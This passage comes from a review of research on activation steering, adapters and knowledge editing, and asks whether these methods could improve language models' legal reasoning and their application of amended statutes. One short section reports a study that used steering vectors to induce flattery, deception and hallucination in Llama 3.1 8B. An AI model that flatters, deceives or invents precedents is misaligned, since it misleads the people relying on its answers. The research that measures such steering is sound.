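The Abstractors also seem to do more than remove content. Qwen2.5-7B judged 83.3% of the abstract syllogisms correctly without steering, but about 96% of ordinary ones with steering. Removing content alone should not make the model more accurate than it is on arguments that had none to begin with. The improvement is probably because training always aimed at an abstract argument that had the correct validity and that the model had judged correctly. The networks could therefore learn to predict the verdict, as K-CAST's vote does. A further test used separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments and chose between them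 using the true answer. Accuracy rose to about 100% in the major languages tested, so the choice of Abstractor was enough to determine the model's answer.

Two of the method's drawbacks would matter in law. Steered models did worse on exam questions, more so in factual subjects than in algebra and formal logic. Maraia and colleagues also acknowledge that some fields may not have suitable abstract versions. Replacing "adequately secret" with X, for example, would remove what a court has to decide. The approach also does not suit every model. In the study of other languages, similar networks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in English from 58.9% to 51.2%.

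### Letting a logic program do the reasoning

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, leave the deduction to a separate program. They first use labelled examples to find sparse-autoencoder features that respond to each concept. While the model reads a question, the system treats every concept whose features exceed a threshold as a true statement. The program applies a set of rules to these statements repeatedly until nothing new follows, and the system then steers the model towards the program's conclusion.

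PrOntoQA uses invented words, so models can't rely on what they know. In one problem, Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, and so on through shumpuses and impuses to zumpuses, which are not fast. The model has to say whether the statement "Alex is not fast" is true. On problems with five such steps, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.3% by itself and 95.3% with ActivationReasoning. GPT-4o, a much larger but now old model, scored 66.4%.

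The researchers gave the rules directly to the logic program, which made all the deductions, so the gain doesn't show that steering taught Llama to reason. Instruction-trained versions of Llama and Gemma still scored about 50% when given the same structured rules, so access to the rules alone doesn't explain the difference.

Steering's only job was to make the model state the program's conclusion, using directions for "True" and "False" that the researchers had picked by hand. Even this worked only within a narrow range of strengths. These are Gemma 2 9B's scores on the five-step problems:

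| Steering strength | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33.8 |
| 0.3 | 75.0 |
| 0.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.5 | 77.0 |
| 0.6 | 34.6 |

The strength affects only this last step, so the program presumably reached the same conclusions every time. Printing them would have avoided the problem.

The first steps are more interesting for law because a lawyer could inspect which facts the system had detected and which rule it had applied. Zhang and Ashley's work on trade-secret factors suggests that some of the relevant facts are detectable. But mistakes in detection, such as confusing a product that could be reverse-engineered with one that had been, would carry through to the conclusion.

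Vague concepts were harder to detect. In a safety test where guessing would score 50%, the system scored up to 95% for animal abuse but no more than 66% for "non-violent unethical behaviour". Helff and colleagues also note that their rules work only with statements that are either true or false, so the rules can't be used to weigh a strong factor against a weak one.

### How far syllogisms resemble law

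Syllogisms have only 24 classically valid forms, so a program can solve them by looking up the form. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that did this, using a language model to help extract the form. It earned a perfect score on one part of a 2026 contest on the content effect. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was poor at judging syllogisms but useful for translating them into formulas for a logic prover.

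A legal claim can take the form of a syllogism too. For example, anyone who uses a trade secret in breach of confidence is liable, the supplier did so, and so the supplier is liable. The supplier could reply that information without adequate protection is not a trade secret, that the process lacked adequate protection, and so the process was not a trade secret. Both arguments are valid, but the parties disagree about the premises, so even a perfect ability to judge validity would not determine who should win.

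Better judgement of validity could still help a model detect a missing element, as in the inventor's case. Researchers could test this by writing complete and incomplete claims for both sympathetic and unsympathetic plaintiffs, then computing the content effect as Bertolazzi and colleagues did.

Lawyers also draw general principles from decided cases (induction) and look for the best explanation of the evidence (abduction). Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, computed separate steering vectors for deduction, induction and abduction and found them nearly unrelated, so a vector that improves one kind of inference may do little for the others. The gains were also smaller than on syllogisms. On a harder test of deduction, their best vectors raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 49.0% to 56.5% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 56.1% to 58.4%. These scores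 exclude responses that ended without an answer, so steering may have changed which responses were counted.

The largest difference is that legal rules have exceptions. In classical logic, a new premise never undoes a valid conclusion, but in law a new fact often does. A company that looks liable for copying a process may escape liability by showing that it worked the process out from a product on sale. *DERELAB* (2026) tests such reasoning and reports that models tend to keep their earlier conclusions when new evidence contradicts them. This bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. For most models it was stronger with default rules, which hold unless an exception applies, than with simpler problems about inherited properties. Extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B, again without steering.

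Believability is also sometimes good evidence in law. If a reading of a statute leads to an absurd result, a court may look for another reading. A model steered to ignore believability might miss the absurdity, and Gemma's lower score on Rulebreakers is some evidence of this risk. The model would need to distinguish an absurd outcome, which can be a good reason to doubt a premise, from sympathy for a plaintiff, which is a poor reason to overlook a missing element. That distinction depends on facts of the dispute that a fixed vector doesn't contain.

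## What can an added vector not supply?

A fixed steering vector can't make a model weigh the facts of two cases differently unless later layers respond to the vector differently in each case. It also can't supply law that the model never learned. Vectors that change with the input avoid the first problem, but most of them need training on examples, much like fine-tuning. Steering can also change a model's answer without changing the reasoning steps that should lead to it. The experiments described here used word puzzles, general reading and mathematics tests, and role play, so applying their results to law is an inference.

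### One shift for every case

Suppose a model judges trade-secret claims by computing a score from its final activation, h, and finds for the plaintiff if the score is above 0.5. If the score is a weighted sum, w · h, then adding a steering vector v gives:

w · (h + v) = w · h + w · v

The last term doesn't contain h, so the vector adds the same amount to the score in every case.

In one invented case, A, the plaintiff had the defendant sign a nondisclosure agreement but hardly restricted access to its files. In another, B, the plaintiff locked its files away but described the process to the defendant without asking for confidentiality. The claim in A should succeed and the claim in B should fail, but the model scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, so it gets both wrong. Correcting A requires a shift of more than +0.1 and correcting B requires a shift of −0.1 or lower, so no single shift can correct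 both.

A shift of +0.2 would still raise accuracy from 0% to 50%, because the model would find for both plaintiffs. Static steering had the same weakness on syllogisms.

To get both cases right, the model has to change how much each fact counts. Suppose it gives a signed agreement a weight of 0.4 and locked files a weight of 0.6. Swapping the weights raises case A's score to 0.6 and lowers case B's to 0.4. Making the same correction through activations would require adding 0.2 in case A and subtracting 0.2 in case B, so the correction would have to depend on the facts.

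### What later layers can do

The example assumes that nothing nonlinear happens after the vector is in place. Researchers usually steer earlier than that, and a later layer can turn one shift into different effects. Suppose the next layer computes:

f(z) = max(z, 0) − 2 max(z − 1, 0)

This function rises until z reaches 1 and then falls. Inputs of 0.4 and 0.6 pass through unchanged. If a vector adds 1 to both, they become 1.4 and 1.6, and the function turns them into 0.6 and 0.4. The same vector corrects both cases by moving them to the falling part of the curve, which reverses their order.

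A transformer's MLPs contain many thousands of such bends. Trained vectors appear to use them, since one of the mathematics vectors Sinii and colleagues trained acted mainly through the final MLP. But this works only if the model already contains a useful bend and training finds a vector that reaches it.

In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved that a wide enough network with random, frozen weights can approximate any continuous function, even if training adjusts only its biases, the constants added to the input of each hidden unit. By chance, a huge random layer will contain units close to those the task needs, and strongly negative biases can switch off the rest.

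In one test, the researchers trained only the biases of a network with 32,000 hidden units. The network learned seven image-recognition tasks, most of them about as well as a fully trained network with roughly 25 million trainable parameters.

So a method that only adds constants can, in principle, create new abilities. Sinii and colleagues, by contrast, interpret their mathematics results under the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has. But the theorem is weak evidence that steering could give a model legal skills. Its proof requires enormously wide networks, and a steering vector has less freedom than a full set of biases because it shifts all the hidden units together. Williams and colleagues also had to train a new set of biases for each task.

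In practice, fixed vectors can fail at quite simple switching. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-7B ten examples of a task, such as turning small letters into capitals. They took the activation at the end of that prompt and inserted it into a new prompt that had no examples. This method is closely related to steering, and it worked well in one direction at a time:

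| Task | Ten examples in the prompt | One inserted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Small letters to capitals | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Capitals to small letters | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Switch each letter to the other case | 1.00 | 0.55 |

In the last task, the model produced the right letter but could not tell which case to use. The researchers suggest that an inserted vector acts like a single example, which lets the model apply only a rank-one map, W = uvᵀ. Every output of such a map is a multiple of u. If W turns x into y and y into x, then both are multiples of u, and y must be either x or −x. This fits two exceptions they found. Copying letters scored 0.98, and giving antonyms, which may roughly reverse a direction, scored 0.73.

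The mathematical analysis covers a simplified transformer, and the results were less clear on other tasks. When the model had to translate in both directions between English and French, even ten examples gave an accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the vector. Still, a legal rule with an exception calls for similar switching. The same vector would have to push the model towards liability when a defendant broke a promise of confidentiality and away from it when the defendant reverse-engineered a product.

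### Vectors that depend on the case

A more direct solution is to compute a different vector for each input. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, did this for classification tasks, such as separating subjective sentences from objective ones. Models usually do better on these tasks when the prompt contains labelled examples. The researchers ran 256 other texts through a model with and without thirty examples in the prompt, and fitted a matrix, M, to predict how the examples changed the final activation. For a new text, they left the examples out and used the matrix instead:

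h becomes h + Mh

This happens at the last layer, where a fixed vector would face the threshold problem directly. On the subjectivity task, the matrix raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 49.8% to 78.8%, close to the 82.3% the model reached with the examples in the prompt. Four earlier methods, which extract task vectors from the examples without such a matrix, scored between 49.4% and 50.0%, no better than guessing. Over eight tasks, the matrix averaged 79.5%, compared with 70.2% for the best earlier method.

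The earlier methods changed different parts of the model, and the matrix holds thousands of times as many numbers as one steering vector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of making the change depend on the input. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* reports a similar advantage in a toy classification task without language models. There, vectors that depended on the activation did better when the task required a complex change, but they needed more data when the task was easy.

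Other systems train a separate network to compute the change to a model's activations. *HyperSteer* (2025) generates a vector from the current prompt and a description of the wanted behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes FLAS, in which a trained network determines how to move an activation towards a described concept. Conditional steering is simpler because it only controls whether a vector is applied or its direction.

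Any of these methods could treat cases A and B differently, but they still need information about which facts matter. Kwon and colleagues' matrix imitates the model's behavior when the prompt contains examples, so it needs a model that can already learn the task from its prompt.

### How closely adapters match fine-tuning

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when changing activations has the same effect as changing weights. A simple MLP computes W₂φ(W₁h), where φ is a nonlinear function. For small changes, its output changes by about:

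steering: W₂ D W₁(Δh)

fine-tuning: W₂ D (ΔW₁)h + (ΔW₂)m

Here Δ marks a change, m is the list of the MLP's hidden-unit values, and D is how strongly each unit responds to a small change in its input. The two effects match if W₁(Δh) equals (ΔW₁)h and the last term is zero. Steering at the MLP's input can't generally reproduce the last term, but adding (ΔW₂)m to the MLP's output can. The match is first-order, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the error.

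The shifts that match fine-tuning contain h or m, so they differ from one input to the next. A fixed vector generally can't provide them. Adila and colleagues therefore used a small trained adapter at the end of every layer:

h becomes h + BAh

A reduces the activation to a few numbers, usually eight, and B expands them into a vector of the original size. The adapter acts after the layer has added its attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream, because the MLP output alone accounted for only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's output.

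The researchers tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on six tests of common sense, science, mathematics and nested calculations. On average, the adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% as many parameters. The adapters beat LoRA in the two smallest models, but LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning in Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

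Adila and colleagues also trained fixed vectors, which averaged between 1.7 and 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. The largest gap between a fixed vector and the adapter in Qwen3-4B came on ListOps, a test of nested calculations. A simplified problem might ask for the largest of 2, 3 and the smaller of 4 and 7, so the model has to work out the inner answer first. These were the scores:

| Method | ListOps accuracy of Qwen3-4B (%) |
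|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77.1 |
| LoRA | 78.0 |
| Adapter with eight directions | 74.0 |
| Adapter with one direction | 63.6 |
| Fixed vectors | 65.3 |

The edit made by the adapter with one direction also changes with the input, but only along one line in each layer. This adapter did slightly worse than the fixed vectors, so the model needed several directions as well as dependence on the input. Fixed vectors lost much less in the other three models, so this may be a weakness of vectors in Qwen rather than in nested reasoning generally.

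Even a flexible adapter can't copy every change to the weights. A layer's output is roughly x + F(x), where x is already in the residual stream and F(x) is what the MLP adds. Fine-tuning the MLP's output weights changes F(x) but leaves x unchanged. An adapter at the end of the layer receives only the sum, so it changes both together. Adila and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 4.1 and illustrate it with a two-dimensional example in which x and F(x) both lie along the first axis, and F(x) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise.

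Suppose the correct output along the first axis is 2x + F(x), and a and b are the numbers that training can adjust:

| | x = 1 | x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original output, x + F(x) | 2 | −1 |
| Correct output, 2x + F(x) | 3 | −2 |
| Fine-tuning alone, x + aF(x) | 1 + a | −1 |
| Adapter alone, b(x + F(x)) | 2b | −b |
| Both, with a = 0.5 and b = 2 | 3 | −2 |

Fine-tuning can't change the output for x = −1, because F(x) is zero there. The adapter would need b to be 1.5 in the first column and 2 in the second. The second axis starts empty, but it doesn't remove the problem, because fine-tuning can put only a multiple of F(x) on it and the adapter can put only a multiple of the sum.

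The example keeps the weights inside F fixed, but full fine-tuning changes them too. Real activations also have thousands of dimensions, so x and F(x) rarely point the same way, and an adapter can partly separate them. The proposition therefore shows that the two methods differ, but not how much that difference reduces performance on a real task.

Training LoRA and the adapter together avoids this restriction. At first the combination barely helped, because both learned to change the same directions. The researchers then limited the adapter to directions at right angles to LoRA's. They report gains of up to 3.8% over either method alone.

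That figure appears to come from Llama 3.2 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where the combination scored 88.5% and a rank-eight LoRA scored 84.7%. But a rank-sixteen LoRA, with only slightly more trainable parameters than the combination, scored 88.4%. Across nine comparisons with this larger LoRA, the combination never scored more than 0.6 points higher, and in one it scored 5.0 points lower. Most of the reported gain might therefore come from training more parameters.

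Adila and colleagues trained their adapters on examples of the tasks, as in ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter could in principle learn to give a nondisclosure agreement more weight in case A and the locked files less weight in case B, but it would need enough correctly decided cases to train on.

### Changing a step or only the answer

Legal analysis is a chain of questions, so it matters whether an intervention changes one of the steps or only the conclusion. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 5, and an intervention changes its internal value to 6. If the next instruction is to double the total, the model should write 12, and if it is to add one, the model should write 7. A vector that only made "12" more likely would produce the right answer for doubling but not for adding one.

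*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports a test like this. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, read a series of moves through eight states. Each state included a hidden bit, 0 or 1, whose value depended on the order of the moves. The researchers used LoRA to train the model to write down the state after every move, under two different sets of rules.

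They then gave the model a correct record of the states so far and edited its activation at the most recently written bit to represent the opposite value, leaving the text unchanged. If the model was computing from that activation, it would apply the next move to the edited state.

The model did this 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under the other, compared with only about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match. They also copied in an activation from another problem where a different bit had come next. The model still followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases, so the edit was not simply carrying over an answer. The main result held in a second model, Mistral 7B, at 93% and 94%.

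The effect of an edit could also last. When the model wrote its own record under the second set of rules, it continued from the edited state about 86% of the time at each of the next three steps.

In this task, the model needed training on the written intermediate states to form a state that researchers could edit. The original model stayed at chance, and so did a version trained on the same moves and final answers without those states.

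Shih and colleagues also tested a common type of steering vector, called a function vector, which they built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads. On one version of the state-tracking task, it produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the direct edit. But it changed the activation more than twice as much as the direct edit did, mostly in directions unrelated to the stored state.

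They then tested function vectors on two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish with Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained ten examples, whose answers were either correct or shuffled so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The natural change is the difference between the model's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. Steering would have to reproduce this change to put the model in its usual state for the task.

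The steering vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. The table shows how far each intervention raised the model's preference for the right answer after a shuffled prompt. It counts the effect of restoring the correct activations at the steered layer and every later one as 100%:

| Intervention | Qwen (%) | Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full size | 54 | 82 |
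| Steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Correct activation at one layer only | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Vector for a different task, at full size | 67 | −3 |

A change of natural size did almost nothing, even when the researchers used the correct activation. Later layers can still attend to the shuffled examples, which may be why restoring one layer wasn't enough. The much larger steering vector worked, but it did so without recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, which means much of the effect was not specific to the task. In Llama, however, only the right vector worked.

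These results cover one task and one layer per model, and the researchers chose the settings because steering worked well there. They edited only the last token of the prompt, so the model could have stored the relevant state elsewhere. The word tasks need only a short answer. The experiments also can't rule out that another steering vector would change a real intermediate step.

The same kind of test would be useful in law. Suppose researchers tried to change a model's finding that the manufacturer's process was secret. The trade-secret claim should then fail, even though the supplier broke its agreement, but a separate claim for breach of contract might survive. A vector that simply pushed the model towards the supplier's side would weaken both claims. The model might also still write that the process was secret and then conclude the opposite.

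Reasoning models already write out intermediate steps, so some may have editable findings without further legal training. But a legal finding such as "adequately secret" is much less clearly defined than a single bit, and the right next step is often open to argument.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering vectors as large as these might put a model in states that it could never reach by reading text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that this almost surely happens, in the strict sense that no prompt produces exactly the same activation as the steered one.

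A model with a limited context can accept only a finite number of prompts, and each prompt produces a single activation at a given layer and position. These activations are therefore a finite set of points in a continuous space. If a randomly chosen vector is added to one of them, the result has zero probability of exactly matching another, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of matching a number on a finite list.

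Researchers compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors aren't random. The proof therefore treats the squared distance between a steered activation and a prompt's activation as a real-analytic function (a type of smooth function) of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only for a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of producing. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so the two activations almost surely differ in a randomly initialised model. An earlier result about training extends this conclusion to trained models. If someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations at the next token will almost surely differ.

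The proof is only about exact matches. It would hold even for a vector a billion times smaller than usual, which would not noticeably affect the output, so it does not show that steered reasoning is abnormal or unreliable. A prompt could still produce a nearly identical activation, or lead to the same words through a different activation. In mathematics, for example, adding "To" to the prompt had much of the effect of one trained vector. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round activations, which could allow some matches, although the researchers found none when testing a model with heavily rounded weights.

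Steering and prompting therefore need separate tests. If a vector improved an open model's legal analysis, a lawyer who can only prompt the model might not get the same result, and no prompt would reproduce exactly the same internal state.

### Is knowledge what steering lacks?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, argue that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't inject knowledge. They tried to produce 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from punctuation habits to impersonations of famous scientists. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They then computed a steering vector at layer 15 in the usual way. GPT-4.1 then scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

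| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar roles, such as a pirate or vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The large difference between personality and public figures fits the idea that a vector can make a model more agreeable but can't give it the knowledge of what Marie Curie discovered.

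But the same model scored 89.1 when prompted to play a public figure, so it must already have known enough to do so. Steering failed to bring out that knowledge. Missing knowledge also doesn't easily explain why steering did so much worse at playing a pirate. A role requires many choices that fit together, and one average direction may not capture them. Steering often did worse than prompting even at writing in capital letters, which needs no biographical facts.

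Steering also lowered the overall quality of the answers. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance to the question was 44.0 and around 80. Answers for public figures lost quality especially early as the steering strength rose, so some of their low scores could reflect poor text rather than missing facts. A better choice of strength or layer might have reduced the damage, since the researchers steered only layer 15 and acknowledge that other behaviours may depend on other layers.

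The results are also uncertain because GPT-4.1 scored answers on how much they sounded like the target, which rewards caricature and doesn't directly measure whether the facts are right. The experiment also used only one fairly small model. A larger one might connect a name to its associated facts more reliably, though these results don't show that it would.

Hallucination was among the easiest behaviours to increase with steering, with scores more than 60 points higher than those from prompting. These vectors were designed to cause hallucination, so the result doesn't show that every vector does. But a vector that makes a model sound more confident about precedents could also make it invent them, so an experiment on legal steering would have to check the model's citations.

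There is also some evidence that a vector can help a model use facts it has learned. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes vectors trained for tasks in which a codename stands for something such as a location. The researchers added each vector only where the codename appeared. They suggest that the base model already represents the hidden concept, and that the vector moves the codename's activation towards that representation, so the model can use what it knows about the concept in other answers.

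When steering fails at a knowledge-heavy task, missing knowledge is probably not the only cause. The vector may point in the wrong direction or be applied to the wrong tokens. If a model has learned a precedent such as *Sandlin*, a vector trained for the purpose and added at the right place might help it recall the case. But a vector computed from the model's activations cannot supply a decision issued after the model's training data ended.

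## Can a model be edited to apply changed law?

A legislature cuts the limitation period for personal injury claims from three years to two, but only for claims that arise on or after 1 January 2025. A pedestrian hit by a car on 1 March 2024 sues on 1 June 2026. The claim is in time because the old three-year period still applies and runs until 1 March 2027. A model edited to "the limitation period is two years" would put the deadline at 1 March 2026 and reject the claim as three months late.

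Editing could in principle give a model knowledge of law it never learned, which a steering vector computed from the model's activations can't do. But current editing methods look like a poor way to keep that knowledge up to date. In the one direct test on statutes, two methods taught models to recite a new text but barely improved how they applied it, and another left three of the four models unable to give usable answers. Letting a model read the right version of the law has worked much better. The legal evidence comes from Chinese, German and Thai law, but the explanations of why edits fail come from experiments on general facts.

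### What a triple leaves out

An editor such as ROME would store the new rule as a subject, relation and object: *limitation period for injury claims*, *is* and *two years*. The actual rule also depends on a date:

period = 3 years if the claim arose before 1 January 2025, otherwise 2 years

The triple has no place for the date, and the edit overwrites a period that still applies to older claims. A claim that arose on 31 December 2024 has a three-year period and expires on 31 December 2027, while one that arose the next day has a two-year period and expires almost a year earlier. Lawyers will therefore need both periods for years.

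An editor could store two triples, one for claims from before 2025 and one for later claims. The model would still have to compare the dates in a client's story with the cut-off and use the right triple. ROME's edit takes effect when the model processes the subject's name, such as "limitation period for pre-2025 injury claims", but a client is more likely to write "a car hit me in March 2024".

The triple is also the same whether an edit corrects a mistake or records a change in the law. The model should drop the three-year figure altogether if the period was always two years, but keep it as the former period if the law changed, because some cases depend on it.

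Real statutes cause the same difficulty. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) collects 312 questions about German law whose answers depend on which version applies. In one, an auditor negligently approves faulty accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, so the company can't recover €200,000 of its loss. Under the current cap of €1.5 million, it could recover the full amount.

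*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. Among Supreme Court decisions, the share is 67.1%.

They also gave 13 open models the correct section of law for each case, either as it stood on the day of the decision or as it stands now. Reading the current text of an amended section lowered the models' scores by an average of 0.25 points out of 10. Scores fell by 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed and did not fall where only the wording had. If the section no longer existed, they fell by 0.79 points. Applying the wrong version would defeat the pedestrian's entire claim, but the average drops are small, probably because the marks cover the whole analysis and the models lose many of them for other reasons.

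Few tests would catch the error. Akarajaradwong and colleagues looked at 53 legal benchmarks and report that none grades a model on the version of the law it applied. (That seems slightly too strong, since Prior and colleagues' test is on their list and has a separate mark for this.)

### Updating Chinese statutes

The most direct test of editing on law is Wang, Su and colleagues' *LeKUBE* (2024). Annotators from leading law schools invented changes to 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, for example by altering the conduct an article covers or the penalty it sets. Because the changes are fictional, no model could have met them in training. The models then had to do four things:

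- recite the new text of an article
- name the article, given its new text
- judge whether a particular detail had changed
- answer a multiple-choice question about a short case, where the change in the law had changed the right answer.

Wang and colleagues tried several ways of teaching the new articles to four Chinese models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. Two were editors in the strict sense: ROME, and Knowledge Neurons, which looks for the neurons that store a fact and changes them. In a third method, Self-Edit, the model writes questions and answers about each new article while reading it, and then trains on them. Full fine-tuning and LoRA used only the articles. The researchers also tested retrieval and, as a best case, put the correct article straight into the prompt. These are the results for Baichuan2, a 13-billion-parameter model:

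| Method | Recites the article (%) | Names the article (%) | Decides the case correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.1 | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| ROME | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 1.1 | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| Self-Edit | 100.0 | 0.6 | 46.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.7 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| LoRA | 1.1 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Retrieval by matching words | 7.2 | 87.2 | 45.0 |
| Correct article in the prompt | 32.2 | 98.9 | 64.4 |

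After Self-Edit, Baichuan2 recited every new article perfectly but decided only eight more of the 180 cases correctly. ChatGLM3, the smallest model, recited 98.3% of the articles after Self-Edit, but the share of cases it decided correctly fell from 41.7% to 33.3%. Self-Edit also damaged Baichuan2's ability to follow instructions. When the researchers asked it to name an article, only 2% of its answers named one.

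ROME did far more damage. Every model except ChatGLM3 scored zero on all tasks but recitation, presumably because they no longer produced readable answers. This was a hard test for ROME, which Meng and colleagues designed for short facts. Here the object of each edit was a whole article, averaging 124 Chinese characters, and the researchers made 180 such edits to the same layer.

Knowledge Neurons and LoRA changed almost nothing, so their results show little about what a successful edit would do. Wang and colleagues trained LoRA at the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a higher one, so a better-tuned LoRA might have learned the articles.

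The case questions are also a noisy measure. A model that applied the old law perfectly would have scored zero because the right answer to every question had changed. Baichuan2 scored 42.2% before any update, so it must often have been guessing or misreading the old law. The other three models decided only 44% to 49% of the cases correctly even with the correct article in the prompt. No method of updating a model's knowledge of the law would have fixed that weakness, though the models of 2026 are much stronger.

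On the cases, retrieval did little better than the training methods, probably because it often found the wrong text. The word-matching system found the correct article for about half of the recitation questions, and a system that compared meanings found it for none.

*LeKUBE* also leaves out the pedestrian's problem, which is working out which version of the law governs a case. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could tell the old law from the new, and left this harder question to later work. A later paper on legal compliance, *AUTOLAW* (2025), edits models with pairs of a scenario and its expected answer instead of statutes. Such an edit could teach a model that the pedestrian's claim is in time without teaching it why, so the model might still get the next claim wrong if the dates were different.

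### Ripple effects

When a limitation period changes, other answers must change with it. Someone injured in February 2025 must now sue by February 2027, so a lawyer who receives the file in March 2027 must say it is too late. The deadline for contract claims, however, should stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls the further changes that an edit should cause "ripple effects" and introduces a test for them called RippleEdits.

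The test uses 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 invented changes to older ones, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit on average. Suppose an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother. The model should then list Prince as the brother's sibling, and include the brother's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do. It should give the same answers when a question calls Prince "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records." It should also still list Prince's real sister as his sibling and give the same answer as before about who his mother is.

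Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the edited fact itself and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so missing knowledge can't explain most of the failures. Models edited with ROME or one of two other methods averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of facts. They nearly always recognised the subject under another name, but did much worse on questions about the edit's logical consequences. With ROME, GPT-J answered 53.8% of these correctly for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has more connected facts to update. A heavily used statute probably has many connected facts to update too.

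The researchers got the best results with a much simpler method, which was to leave the weights alone and begin the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On average, this beat ROME by 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 points in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. LLaMA's mistakes were also less dangerous for a lawyer, who would much rather see "unknown" than a wrong deadline. With the new fact in the prompt, 71% of its failures were refusals to commit to an answer, compared with 45% after ROME.

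*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) extracted rules from a database of facts and used them to write questions about the consequences of each edit. After fine-tuning on the new facts, GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 out of 100 on the edited facts and 0.5 on related ones. Knowledge Neurons showed the opposite pattern, scoring 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on the related ones. These results add less than the paper's date suggests, because it tested only GPT-2 models, which date from 2019 and scored below 25 even on the edited facts. Some of the rules also aren't logically valid. One infers a husband's nationality from his wife's citizenship, so a model that didn't draw that conclusion might be right.

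### Why an edit can act too late

Yao, Fang and colleagues offer an explanation for these failures in *CaKE* (2025). They traced how a model answers a question such as "What is the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" when it has to reply at once. The early layers identify France at the end of the phrase describing the country. The middle layers carry this to the last word of the question, and later layers use it to find the currency. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of France with one of China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. Such swaps worked 85% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B.

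If someone uses ROME to change the currency of France, the edit takes effect in an early layer, where the model processes the word "France". This question doesn't contain that word, and the model works out which country it is about only after the edited layer, so it gives the old currency. Researchers call this "hopping too late". An edit in a late layer fails when the edited fact is the first step of the chain, because the model has already used the old version before it reaches the edit.

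In legal analysis, a model usually has to classify the facts before it can look up the rule. When the pedestrian describes an accident, the model has to classify it as a personal injury before it can look up the limitation period. An early edit tied to the words "injury claim" might never take effect. None of these studies tested this on legal questions, but if the explanation is right, ROME should do worst when the model has to apply a rule to a client's story.

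He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, measured how much the position of the edited fact matters. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and questions with two steps. They then tried a remedy called redundant editing, which stores the same fact in several layers so that at least one copy comes late enough:

| Edited layers | Correct when the edited fact is needed first (%) | Correct when it is needed second (%) | Average (%) | Similar subjects left intact (%) |
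|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
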